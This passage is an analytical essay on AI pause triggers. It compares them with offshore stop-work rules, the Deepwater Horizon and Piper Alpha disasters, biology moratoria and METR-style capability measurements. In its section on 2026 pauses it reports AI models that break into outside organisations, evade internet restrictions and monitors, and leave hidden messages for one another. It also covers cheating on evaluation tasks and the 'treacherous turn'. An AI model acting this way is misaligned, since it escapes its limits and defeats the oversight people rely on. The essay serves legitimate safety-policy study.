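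The top level also soon applied to a routine product. On 27 October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, an inexpensive model for routine office work, which it also rates Critical in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), it costs half as much to use as the model it replaced and keeps the protections built for Astra. The framework is meant to allow this if those protections are good enough. But it has no level above Critical, so a later model could be far more dangerous and still have the same label. A nuclear scale can end at general emergency because the public is already being protected by then. For AI research, the jump from High to Critical is even larger, from a helpful engineering assistant to fully automated research, with no level in between.

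Altman and Brockman's proposed capability thresholds would add steps between and above the present ones. The first would test monitoring, the protection that weakened with Astra. OpenAI wants the limits to change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers could then correct a badly placed threshold, as Germany did when vaccines arrived, but they could also raise one just because it had become inconvenient.

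## The case for stopping after an incident or an objection

A graded scale works only if people can describe each level of danger before they reach it, and in a new kind of work, nobody may know what the danger will look like. Surgical teams face a small version of this problem, which is why they count the swabs before closing a wound. If one is missing, they look for it without first estimating how likely it is to be inside the patient. A nurse who only suspects a problem can also speak up, and a good surgeon will wait.

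A pause trigger for AI could work the same way. The rule would name an event, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, or let certain people call a halt when something worries them. It would not need the known safety limit, tested model and calibration data that the reactor method depends on. It might also be easier to obey, because people accept a stop more readily when something has just gone wrong.

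### The right to stop a job offshore

*Stop-work authority* is the right and duty of any worker to halt a task they think is dangerous. American rules have required it on offshore oil and gas installations since 2013, and the online federal regulations (eCFR) list it among the 17 elements of an operator's safety programme. Under the rule, as worded in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, everyone on the installation must be able to stop work or refuse a task, "without fear of reprisal", when an imminent risk could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

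The rule does not require an instrument reading. Anyone who receives an order to stop must obey it immediately, so a deckhand can overrule a manager. The order stands until the person with final authority on the installation finds that the danger has passed. OSHAcademy, a training provider, advises operators to teach the procedure to all new staff and review it at safety meetings.

The rule was a response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 20 April 2010, when a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and started an 87-day oil spill. The rig's owner, Transocean, and its client, BP, already told workers that anyone could stop a job, but nobody did so that evening, even though the crew had a very good reason to.

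The crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave a well it had finished drilling. Heavy drilling mud had held down the oil and gas until then, but now the cement at the bottom would have to. To check the cement, the crew ran a *negative pressure test*. They took some of the weight off the well, let the pressure in the drill pipe fall to zero and watched whether it stayed there. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero. Instead, it kept returning and eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch.

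Members of the crew put this down to a "bladder effect", in which mud higher up was supposedly pressing on the fluid below. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill*, nobody in the industry has come forward to confirm that such an effect exists. BP's supervisors then moved the test to the kill line, a second pipe into the same well. Nothing flowed from it for thirty minutes, so at about 7:55 p.m. they declared the test a success, and the drill crew agreed, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. A federal court called the kill-line result "obviously a false reading" and held that the test had failed, according to findings quoted in Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*.

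There were more chances to stop over the next two hours. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* reports that the drill pipe pressure rose after the crew shut off the pumps at 9:08, and that at 9:30 two senior members of the drill crew noticed that the pressures in the two pipes differed. The well blew out before 10. A knowledgeable BP engineer was visiting the rig, but nobody asked him about the test. Energy Voice reports that the presidential commission on the spill concluded that "the blowout might never have happened" if anyone had consulted him or an engineer on shore.

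The crew did not knowingly risk their lives. One of the commission's investigators, Sean Grimsley, said in The Hill's *Gulf spill investigators wonder why rig workers didn’t raise alarm over test* that the men had "talked themselves into believing" the result. He added that neither the industry nor the government had any guidelines for interpreting the test. This is a difficulty for anyone who prefers judgement to numerical limits. The right to stop work is useful only to someone who believes the work is dangerous, and a written limit on how far the pressure could recover would have made it much harder for the crew to explain the result away.

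### Piper Alpha

The 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a British platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. An explosion on the evening of 6 July started a fire. Some of the people who needed to stop work were on two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, which were connected to Piper Alpha by pipelines and kept pumping. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, their crews could see the platform burning but did not feel empowered to shut down production without instructions from shore. Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha* attributes the delay in shutting down to company pressure to maintain production.

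An earlier stop might not have saved the platform, so a stop can come too late even when the fire is obvious. SPE's *Process Safety* attributes the size of the disaster mainly to the amount of oil and gas already in the high-pressure pipelines. An unsigned analysis on the blog moonmetrix argues that nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time, but that shutting the oil lines would probably have made a difference.

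Production had also taken priority before the explosion. Steve Rae, who survived the fire, told a National Academies workshop that the platform normally closed for three to six weeks in summer so that workers could remove and test its safety valves. In 1988 the owner, Occidental, considered the income too valuable to give up and had the work done while the platform kept running. Gas first escaped at a pump where workers had removed one of those valves.

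The nearest equivalent of Tartan and Claymore in AI may be a cloud company that supplies the computing power for another company's training run. If the run went wrong, the cloud company's staff would need to know whether they could cut off the computing power without first hearing from the customer or their own head office.

### What keeps people from stopping a job

Most of the evidence on how often workers use their authority to stop work comes from surveys. In 2010 the RAD Group, a safety-training firm, asked more than 2,600 employees about unsafe acts and conditions they had seen at work. They said they had stepped in about two times in five. Many who kept quiet had expected the other person to become angry or defensive, or thought speaking up would change nothing. The firm sells training for this problem, so the figure may be too low, but people also tend to remember themselves as braver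 than they were, which would push it up.

Norway's offshore regulator regularly surveys thousands of workers. Large majorities say that they stop work when they think it is dangerous, yet a sizeable minority also say that production comes before safety in practice. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) took the title of their study of the subject from a common worry, *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."*

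Fear of punishment matters too. Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and rigs, surveyed the crew of Deepwater Horizon about a month before the blowout. About 46% thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The 2013 rule's ban on reprisals addresses this fear, but it can do little about an angry colleague or a missed deadline.

An engineer at an AI company would probably feel these pressures strongly. Stopping a large training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, perhaps over a false alarm, while competitors continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts relieves some of this pressure by making a pause the default. An engineer who follows the rule needs a reason to continue, and will pause the run if unsure.

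### Accident reports in laboratories

American biology laboratories rely more on reporting than on a universal right to stop work. The *NIH Guidelines*, the National Institutes of Health's rules for work with engineered genetic material, apply to any institution that receives NIH money for such research. An institution must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days, and must immediately report any spill or accident in a high-containment laboratory that may have exposed someone. The NIH can suspend funding for violations, and universities generally authorise their own biosafety committees to halt a project.

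People can disagree about whether even a simple event counts as an incident. In December 2019, a trainee at the University of Wisconsin was working with ferrets infected with an engineered bird flu virus when an air hose came off the trainee's respirator. The university decided that no exposure had occurred and told the NIH about two months later. The NIH replied that it should have been told immediately, as the journalist Alison Young reported in 2023. A rule that stops AI training after "a serious incident" would lead to the same kind of argument, with far more money at stake.

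### Four moratoria in biology

A *moratorium* is a temporary stop to a whole class of work. Biologists and governments have imposed four prominent ones since 1974. The last three concern *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, usually to learn which natural changes to watch for.

| Moratorium | Trigger | What stopped | What could continue | Length |
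|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists' objections to planned experiments | Giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance; joining animal-virus DNA to DNA that copies itself in bacteria | Most other gene-splicing | About 7 months |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | Alarm over two completed experiments | Making the virus spread more easily between mammals | Tests of strains found in nature | About a year, announced as 60 days |
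| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Accidents at federal laboratories | New funding for making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Work on natural strains; projects with an exemption | Just over 3 years |
| US order of May 2025 | Concern that research could start a pandemic | Federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any pathogen | Exceptions that agencies report to the White House | Until a new policy, due in September 2025 |

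The first moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments began with an objection. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Three years later Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could consider the risks. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have followed it, and the meeting replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Since no accident had happened, this is good evidence that an objection can stop work before anyone is hurt, though the field was then small and largely academic, and few people stood to lose money by waiting.

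The bird flu moratorium came later in the process, after the viruses had been made, so it could prevent only further experiments. By the autumn of 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. An American advisory board asked them to withhold details from publication. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including both team leaders, agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted until scientists declared it over in January 2013.

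Real accidents set off the third moratorium, but they did not involve the experiments it stopped. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. Forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a government storeroom, and the CDC disclosed that it had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with deadly H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill. In October the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research and asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The accidents were not evidence about the value of those experiments, but they showed that well-run laboratories make basic mistakes, which made an escape more plausible. The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects, and the agency later exempted about half of them. The pause ended in December 2017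 with a new review process.

No new accident preceded the order of May 2025, but President Trump's administration had long argued that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The order stopped federal funding of the work in countries such as China and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Its definition covers many more organisms than the 2014 pause did, and researchers complained that they could not tell which projects it included. In July 2025 the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The government missed its 120-day deadline for writing the policy, so the interim suspension became open-ended.

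All four moratoria applied to a type of work, whoever was doing it, although the two American ones covered only federally funded research. Each allowed related research to continue. A comparable moratorium for AI might bar every company from letting models change their own training code, while allowing other training to continue.

### The AI pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, mostly in response to incidents.

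| Event | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet; training of models meant for release | Two weeks for the training |
| Anthropic finds that Claude broke into three organisations (30 July) | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks |
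| An OpenAI agent gets round internet restrictions (20 September) | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use of tools by the most capable models | Until 1 October |
| Researchers raise safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | The planned October release | No end date announced |
| No incident (30 November) | Anthropic | Initial training of the next model | At least six weeks |

The first of these began when OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Four other services were involved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model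 learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release next. Smaller training runs and work on products continued. OpenAI said it also slowed down because of early signs that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, so a capability threshold contributed to this pause as well.

On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among similar incidents, including one at Meta in August. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

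The September pause shows how hard it can be to carry out a stop. During a search task, an agent that was not supposed to have live internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert, which a human reviewer acknowledged. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the automatic shutdown OpenAI had expected did not happen, and people were unsure whether the run was meant to stop. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, that was five times as long as OpenAI's August policy allowed. OpenAI then stopped all other training and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would never resume training the model involved.

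Reports differ on what triggered the wider stop. OpenAI attributed it to the agent's escape on 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked it to the disclosure a few hours earlier that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The length of the stop depends on the starting date. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives 11 days, the time from the escape to the restart. The wider stop, announced on 25 September, lasted about six days.

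OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to something closer to an objection than an incident. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout over safety concerns raised by its researchers, and that the company needed to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* includes a quotation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Halting the release did not in itself limit OpenAI's use of the model in its own research, where self-acceleration would take place.

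No incident prompted Anthropic's delay of 30 November. Amodei said the decision was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January and may extend the delay. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dozens of employees have moved to safety and security work, and over 100 more are to follow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

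These pauses are better evidence than any published threshold that AI companies will sometimes stop. On an oil rig anyone can call a halt, and a moratorium applies to every laboratory doing the same work, but each AI pause was one company's decision about its own models. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing "would pose an unacceptable safety risk", and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both promises leave the judgement to the company that would lose by stopping. Amodei considers even six weeks a substantial concession, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

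The independent evaluators Amodei wants inside each company could help here. According to UA.News, they would check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They would have access like an employee's, and an employee on a rig has the right to stop the job. Giving the evaluators that right would require only a small change to the written proposal, but it would be a large change for the companies.

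### Whether small incidents come first

The main objection to incident triggers is that they fire only after something has gone wrong. This is tolerable if people can repair the damage. In 1977 a strain of influenza almost identical to one from the early 1950s appeared and spread around the world. It probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and no moratorium could have stopped it once it was spreading. If, in the first serious AI incident, a model copied itself to computers its developer could not reach, or altered its successors without anyone noticing, a pause afterwards might achieve just as little.

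Defenders of incident triggers reply that small incidents usually come before disasters, and the history of accidents gives them considerable support. In December 2009, four months before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, gas surged up a well beneath another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after the crew had relied on a negative pressure test. That crew regained control. In March 2010, gas entered the Deepwater Horizon's own well, and the crew took about half an hour to notice. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* likewise describes early warnings and missed opportunities before that disaster.

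But neither the companies nor the regulator stopped work on Deepwater Horizon because of these events. Transocean wrote up the lessons of the North Sea incident, but they did not reach the rig's crew. Managers were also tracking injuries, which are a poor guide to the pressure in a well. On the day of the blowout, visiting executives praised the crew for seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The government's six-month halt to deepwater drilling came only after the disaster.

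In AI, small incidents have so far come first. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* says that since July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models taking actions their developers had not planned or had prohibited, without significant consequences. IT Brief New Zealand describes a milder case, in which an OpenAI model trying to clear some stuck programs issued a command that would have ended every process it was permitted to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI had suspended the model's internal use and found gaps in its controls before widening access again.

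The companies also seem to learn from these incidents, though unevenly. In July, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every training run with tools. It expanded the monitoring in August, and in September an alert did reach a person. However, Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the first incident did not prevent the second.

An incident can trigger a stop only if somebody notices it. OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour in July to training runs in May and June, when models that were supposed to be isolated began leaving messages for one another. The company discovered this only after the break-in at Hugging Face, as TheZvi stresses. Google's models broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. If small incidents stay hidden for months, people may not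 act until a larger one occurs.

More capable models could make this worse. Unlike a leaking well, a model may be able to hide signs of danger. OpenAI has already found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version that he called the *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and acts against people only once they can no longer stop it. Incidents would then become rarer as the danger grew, so a year without them would not show that the system was safe. Nobody has observed a full treacherous turn, but the defenders' reply would fail completely if one occurred.

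Self-accelerating research poses a different difficulty because it can speed up without any incident. A company's models could do twice as much useful research as they did last year without any security breach, and most of the staff would be pleased. An incident trigger would have to rely on signs that people are losing oversight of the work. A company could agree to stop, for example, if an agent changed a training run without permission, or if reviewers found a serious fault that one model had passed on to the next. Researchers could also object that they no longer understood why a new model was better than the last. In 1971 Berg postponed his experiment over a question he could not answer, but he had no investors or competitors to consider.

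## Whether the acceleration of AI research can be measured well enough

AI research can speed up without any incident. To catch this, someone has to measure the pace of research, or the abilities behind it, well enough to justify a costly stop. Reactor operators, stock exchanges and health agencies all act on measurements, but the quality of those measurements varies a great deal.

| | Neutron flux | S&P 500 | COVID-19 cases in Germany |
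|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures it | The plant's operator, under inspection | The company that publishes the index | Laboratories and local health offices |
| How often | Continuously | Every few seconds or faster during trading | Daily, with some reports days late |
| Error | A few per cent, with regular checks against the reactor's heat output | Almost none, apart from old prices just after the opening | May miss half of all infections |
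| Link to the harm | Close, since flux shows how much heat the fuel is producing | Loose | Fairly close at first, weaker after vaccination |

A share index is an exact number but a poor guide to whether a market is about to break down. It triggered a needless halt in 1997 and failed to trigger one during the 2010 crash. Exchanges can tolerate such errors because a halt usually lasts 15 minutes. Germany used late and incomplete Covid case counts to decide when to close schools, so each error mattered more. An AI pause would be more like a school closure than a 15-minute halt, and the measures proposed for triggering one are no better than the case counts.

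### METR's time horizon

The best-known of these measures is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds 50% of the time. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the 50% point. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 70% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of about ten hours.

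METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its test collection includes enough tasks that the model fails. By the spring of 2026, it had too few. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and said that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores those attempts. Counting them as failures lowers the figure, and counting them as successes raises it. There are reasonable arguments for both, since cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. A pause trigger would need a rule for scoring cheated tasks before the test, because afterwards the company could argue for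 the scoring that let it continue.

In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A model slightly above a limit in February could therefore have been below it in April without changing.

The human task times behind METR's time horizons are also uncertain. METR treats them as exactly known, although a time may come from a few attempts or, if nobody finished the task, from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results without that assumption. The intervals became 14% wider, and counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than average, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

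The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount does not affect how quickly they double. The error may not be uniform if more skilled people did the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. The robustness of the doubling time seems to favour a trigger based on how fast the time horizon is growing over one based on a fixed length.

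However, a growth-based trigger could give a false alarm. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly become harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If there are similar easy stretches among longer tasks, the time horizon could start doubling faster without any change in the pace of research.

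METR published new results on 20 November, based partly on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR can therefore measure longer time horizons than before, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

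### A setpoint for the two-month limit

The method for setting reactor trip points can illustrate what these errors would mean for a pause trigger, though nobody has proposed the result as a rule. The calculation below uses the suggested halt at a two-month time horizon as the analytical limit, the point by which the stop has to begin. At 167 working hours a month, two months is 334 hours.

The first allowance is for measurement error. The upper bound for Claude Mythos Preview, 55 hours, is 3.44 times the point value of 16. If a reading can be too low by that factor, a model that has really reached 334 hours might read only 97:

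334 ÷ 3.44 ≈ 97 hours

The second allowance is for the time between readings. If METR tests the best models every three months and the time horizon doubles every four, it can grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or 1.68, before anyone looks again:

97 ÷ 1.68 ≈ 58 hours

Because errors in the time horizon are multiplicative, the limit here is divided by the allowances, whereas a reactor engineer would subtract them. This gives a setpoint of 58 hours. Nobody could have used it with METR's spring 2026 tasks, because it is more than three times the highest reading METR considered reliable.

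METR's longer tasks may have made a time horizon of 58 hours measurable, but AI models have almost reached that level. A working week is about 40 hours, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon takes just under two months to rise from 40 to 58 hours. OpenAI released Astra at the beginning of September. If Astra was typical of the trend, the best models passed the 58-hour setpoint around the start of November, before METR had published the reading.

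The setpoint would be lower still if it allowed for a possible error of a factor of 2.3 from the human times. If that error is independent of the first, engineers would combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (on a logarithmic scale, because the errors multiply), giving a setpoint of about 45 hours. If the errors might depend on each other, engineers would count both in full and get 25 hours, which Astra had already passed in September. With ordinary engineering margins, a limit that sounds far away would therefore require a halt at about the present level of AI.

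Developers could postpone the halt by paying for better measurements. If METR could reduce the first factor from 3.44 to 1.5 and test the best models every month, the setpoint would rise from 58 to about 187 hours. At the current pace, models would reach the higher setpoint about six months later than the lower one.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Those figures leave out *under-elicitation*, which makes a model look weaker than it is. Eliciting an ability means drawing it out with clear instructions, suitable tools and enough computing power. A capable model will get a low score if testers word the instructions badly or end each attempt early to save money. Poor testing almost always underestimates a model's ability, because it does not help the model solve problems that are beyond it, except through cheating or leaked answers.

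Repeating a test does not correct an error that always goes in the same direction. Suppose testers measure a model 16 times, and each result is off by a random 20% or so. The errors partly cancel, and the average is off by only about 5%. But if unsuitable tools halve the model's measured time horizon in every test, the average is half the true value however many tests there are. Reactor engineers count one-sided errors in full for this reason. If under-elicitation could hide up to half of a model's time horizon, the setpoint in the illustration would fall from 58 hours to 29.

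Outside testers are especially likely to underestimate what AI companies' models can do. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as ordinary users do, and so get much more out of the same model. He adds that the companies have stronger unreleased models. If he is right, a tester with public access would be measuring an older model and getting less out of it than its developer does.

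Karnofsky suggested designing cheap tests so that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the hardest test too. Nobody would then need to run the hardest test on that model. Under-elicitation also weakens this approach, because a failure is only reassuring if the testers have brought out everything the model can do. A failure would be even less reassuring if models learned to behave differently when tested.

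### Measuring the pace of research directly

Anthropic has tried in two ways to measure the acceleration of research itself.

One measure is Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not fully independent. If a newer model gives the same work higher ratings, the index will rise.

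The index also measures a share of the work rather than its speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But the share might rise well before the pace does, because people hand over work before they have learned to organise everything else around it. That would make the index a useful early warning, if outsiders could repeat the ratings.

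The second measure is Anthropic's test for whether its research is going twice as fast as it would without AI, which is the threshold in its safety policy. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. It was less confident of this than before because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

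A private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the overall figure had passed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

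METR also made its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal test scores, computing budgets and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

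METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI produces the index by combining many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results of several variants of the calculation, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an earlier figure from Anthropic.

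| Estimated acceleration at Anthropic | Who made the estimate, and from what |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic, public risk report, August 2026 |
| Just below 2, possibly above | Anthropic, private version of that report |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, September |
| 1.7 | Anthropic, documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | METR, November, including unreleased models |
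| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR, with other choices in the analysis |
| 1.4 | METR, with models from all developers |

These figures are too rough to show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two. But almost every estimate shows some acceleration, and none comes near five, the factor in OpenAI's Critical threshold. A rough measurement can show that a company is far from a limit but not whether it has crossed one nearby, so a company with rough measurements should act before it gets close. The upper bound of METR's interval is about 1.5 times the central estimate, so a setpoint to protect a limit of two would be roughly 1.4. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.5 in September was already above that.

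The threshold can also be defined in two ways. Anthropic compares the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compares it with the company's earlier pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, then AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. Anthropic would then be at the threshold by METR's definition but below it by its own. This ignores the help Anthropic already had from AI before October 2025, which would raise the 1.7 somewhat. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom TheZvi also quotes, reads Anthropic's policy and the report together as showing that "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

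Even "twice as fast" assumes that each point on the index is an equal step. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, unlike degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. If the index rises more easily at its upper end, Anthropic could seem to speed up without doing anything differently. METR also considered whether the company's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then.

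Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is no substitute for measuring it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointed to research showing that people judge such productivity gains badly. Even if the estimates were accurate, research might not speed up as much, because someone who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish.

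The public can check very little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, and it would apply to almost any close measurement of AI research. Anyone can look up the S&P 500, but a trigger based on the pace of research would probably have to rely on inspectors whose evidence the public cannot see. In this case, a single measurement at one company took eleven weeks for a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff.

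### Tests and real work

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index both rely mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but much of research can't be checked this way. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch cautions that the acceleration it has found since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them were at the top of its capabilities index.

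OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time on two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours. METR's comparable figure for the best models is about a working week, more than ten times as long.

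Some of this gap arises because real work is messy. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they keep handing over harder tasks, the success rate will understate the progress. The same article puts OpenAI's pace on an in-house version of Epoch's index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, far less than METR found at Anthropic.

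In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. This is a strong argument against using the time horizon as a direct measure of research ability, but it gives less reason to relax, because OpenAI's own success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Much of AI research also consists of checkable tasks, so models could speed it up considerably while remaining poor at judging philosophical arguments.

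### Whether several rough measures are enough

One way to avoid these problems is to measure something easier, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pause based on this measure, with an initial ceiling of, for example, 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can define the ceiling precisely and apply it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on what testers manage to get the finished model to do.

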